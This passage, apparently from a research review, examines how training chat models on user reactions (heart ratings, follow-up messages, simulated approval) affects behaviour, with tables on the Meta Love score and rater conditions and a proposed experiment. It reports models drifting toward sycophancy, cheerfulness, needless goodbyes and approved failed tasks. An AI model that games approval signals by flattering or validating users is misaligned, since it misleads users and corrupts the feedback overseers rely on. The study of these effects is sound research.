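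Meta tested a similar signal more systematically. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. Users did this for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers combined this "Love" score with helpfulness and safety scores based on annotators' judgments, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

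| Weight on the Love score | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful, and their safety scores fell somewhat. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and with the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when nothing in the conversation called for it. The researchers saw no such repetition with the smaller weight. That is a fairly benign result, but they didn't report a test for manipulation, and the Love reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

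Short-sighted training would be expected to produce the goodbyes, whereas a model that received credit for later hearts would have a reason to keep the conversation going. Han and colleagues suggest retention (whether users come back) as a possible future signal. Using it would change this incentive.

Other researchers train models on what users write after a response. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model built from real conversations, with an extra step to keep users' annoyance from counting against justified safety refusals. The researchers report that it works well for further training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

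### When the user can't see the result

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) varied what simulated users could see. Small models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that the users had seemed to approve. A separate, frozen model read the users' reactions and decided which counted as approval, so the learner couldn't change the model interpreting them.

In an online shop, users knew whether they had received the right product. An early interpreter wrongly counted polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" as approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version kept four of five runs at 53–60 points after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached when they learned from true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to 9–22, although their lessons remained mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes this to too few lessons.

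In a customer service test, users saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done the task. The interpreter read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it approved, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The two tests differ in other ways, and in this one even learning from true outcomes lowered the overall score. Still, the 80% figure shows that a separate interpreter can't supply information that the users never had.

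These cases broke different combinations of the conditions that classic chat training had roughly met:

| Case | Rater separate from user | No credit for later ratings | Accurate ratings | No choice of models by users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, one reply | Broken | Met | Broken by design | Broken: they evaluated the highest-rated version |
| Williams and colleagues, two replies | Broken | Broken | Broken by design | Broken in the same way |
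| GPT-4o update | Broken for the added signal | Apparently met | Partly broken | Broken |
| Han and colleagues | Broken for the Love score | Apparently met | Partly broken | They propose using the Love score, among other checks |
| Kongsilp, customer service | Broken | Broken within each conversation | Broken | Met |

OpenAI and Meta have both described using user feedback signals, but a search found no statement of how much weight these signals carry in training late-2026 models.

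### A comparison that would separate the causes

No published study seems to have trained one model on users' ratings of responses in their own conversations and another on independent readers' ratings of the same responses. Such a study could have each participant serve as both user and independent rater by rating replies in their own conversation and in a stranger's, with the same instructions and information for both.

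Let $u$ be the user's rating, $s$ the stranger's, $v$ a validating reply and $f$ a frank one. The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta=\big[u(v)-u(f)\big]-\big[s(v)-s(f)\big]$$

If the user gives the replies 8 and 6 while the stranger gives them 6 and 7, then $\Delta=2-(-1)=3$. A rater's general tendency to give high scores cancels out, as it does when raters compare responses.

The researchers could randomly make the assistant's earlier messages flattering or plain. If $\Delta$ is larger after flattery, earlier contact has influenced the user's ratings, and rater separation is designed to block that influence. If $\Delta$ is just as large for the first reply, the user's personal stake is a likelier cause. Showing both raters whether the booking went through would reveal how much of the problem comes from missing information.

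The next step would be to train copies of one model on each set of ratings, once with credit for single replies and once with credit for whole conversations. The final test should use measured outcomes, because neither group's ratings can show which group judged better. Users may have good reasons to disagree with strangers, because they know what they meant to ask.

The closest data come from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared how often people preferred the more validating of two responses with how often they preferred the less validating one. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the more validating response led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts. It led by 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where hired workers played the user, and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from recruited annotators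 in five countries.

Anthropic's workers had taken part in the conversations they judged, so contact with the model doesn't by itself produce a margin as large as Chatbot Arena's. A personal stake might explain the larger margin. For claims of all kinds, the margin rose from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. But the datasets also differed in their prompts, responses, people and instructions, any of which could account for the gap.
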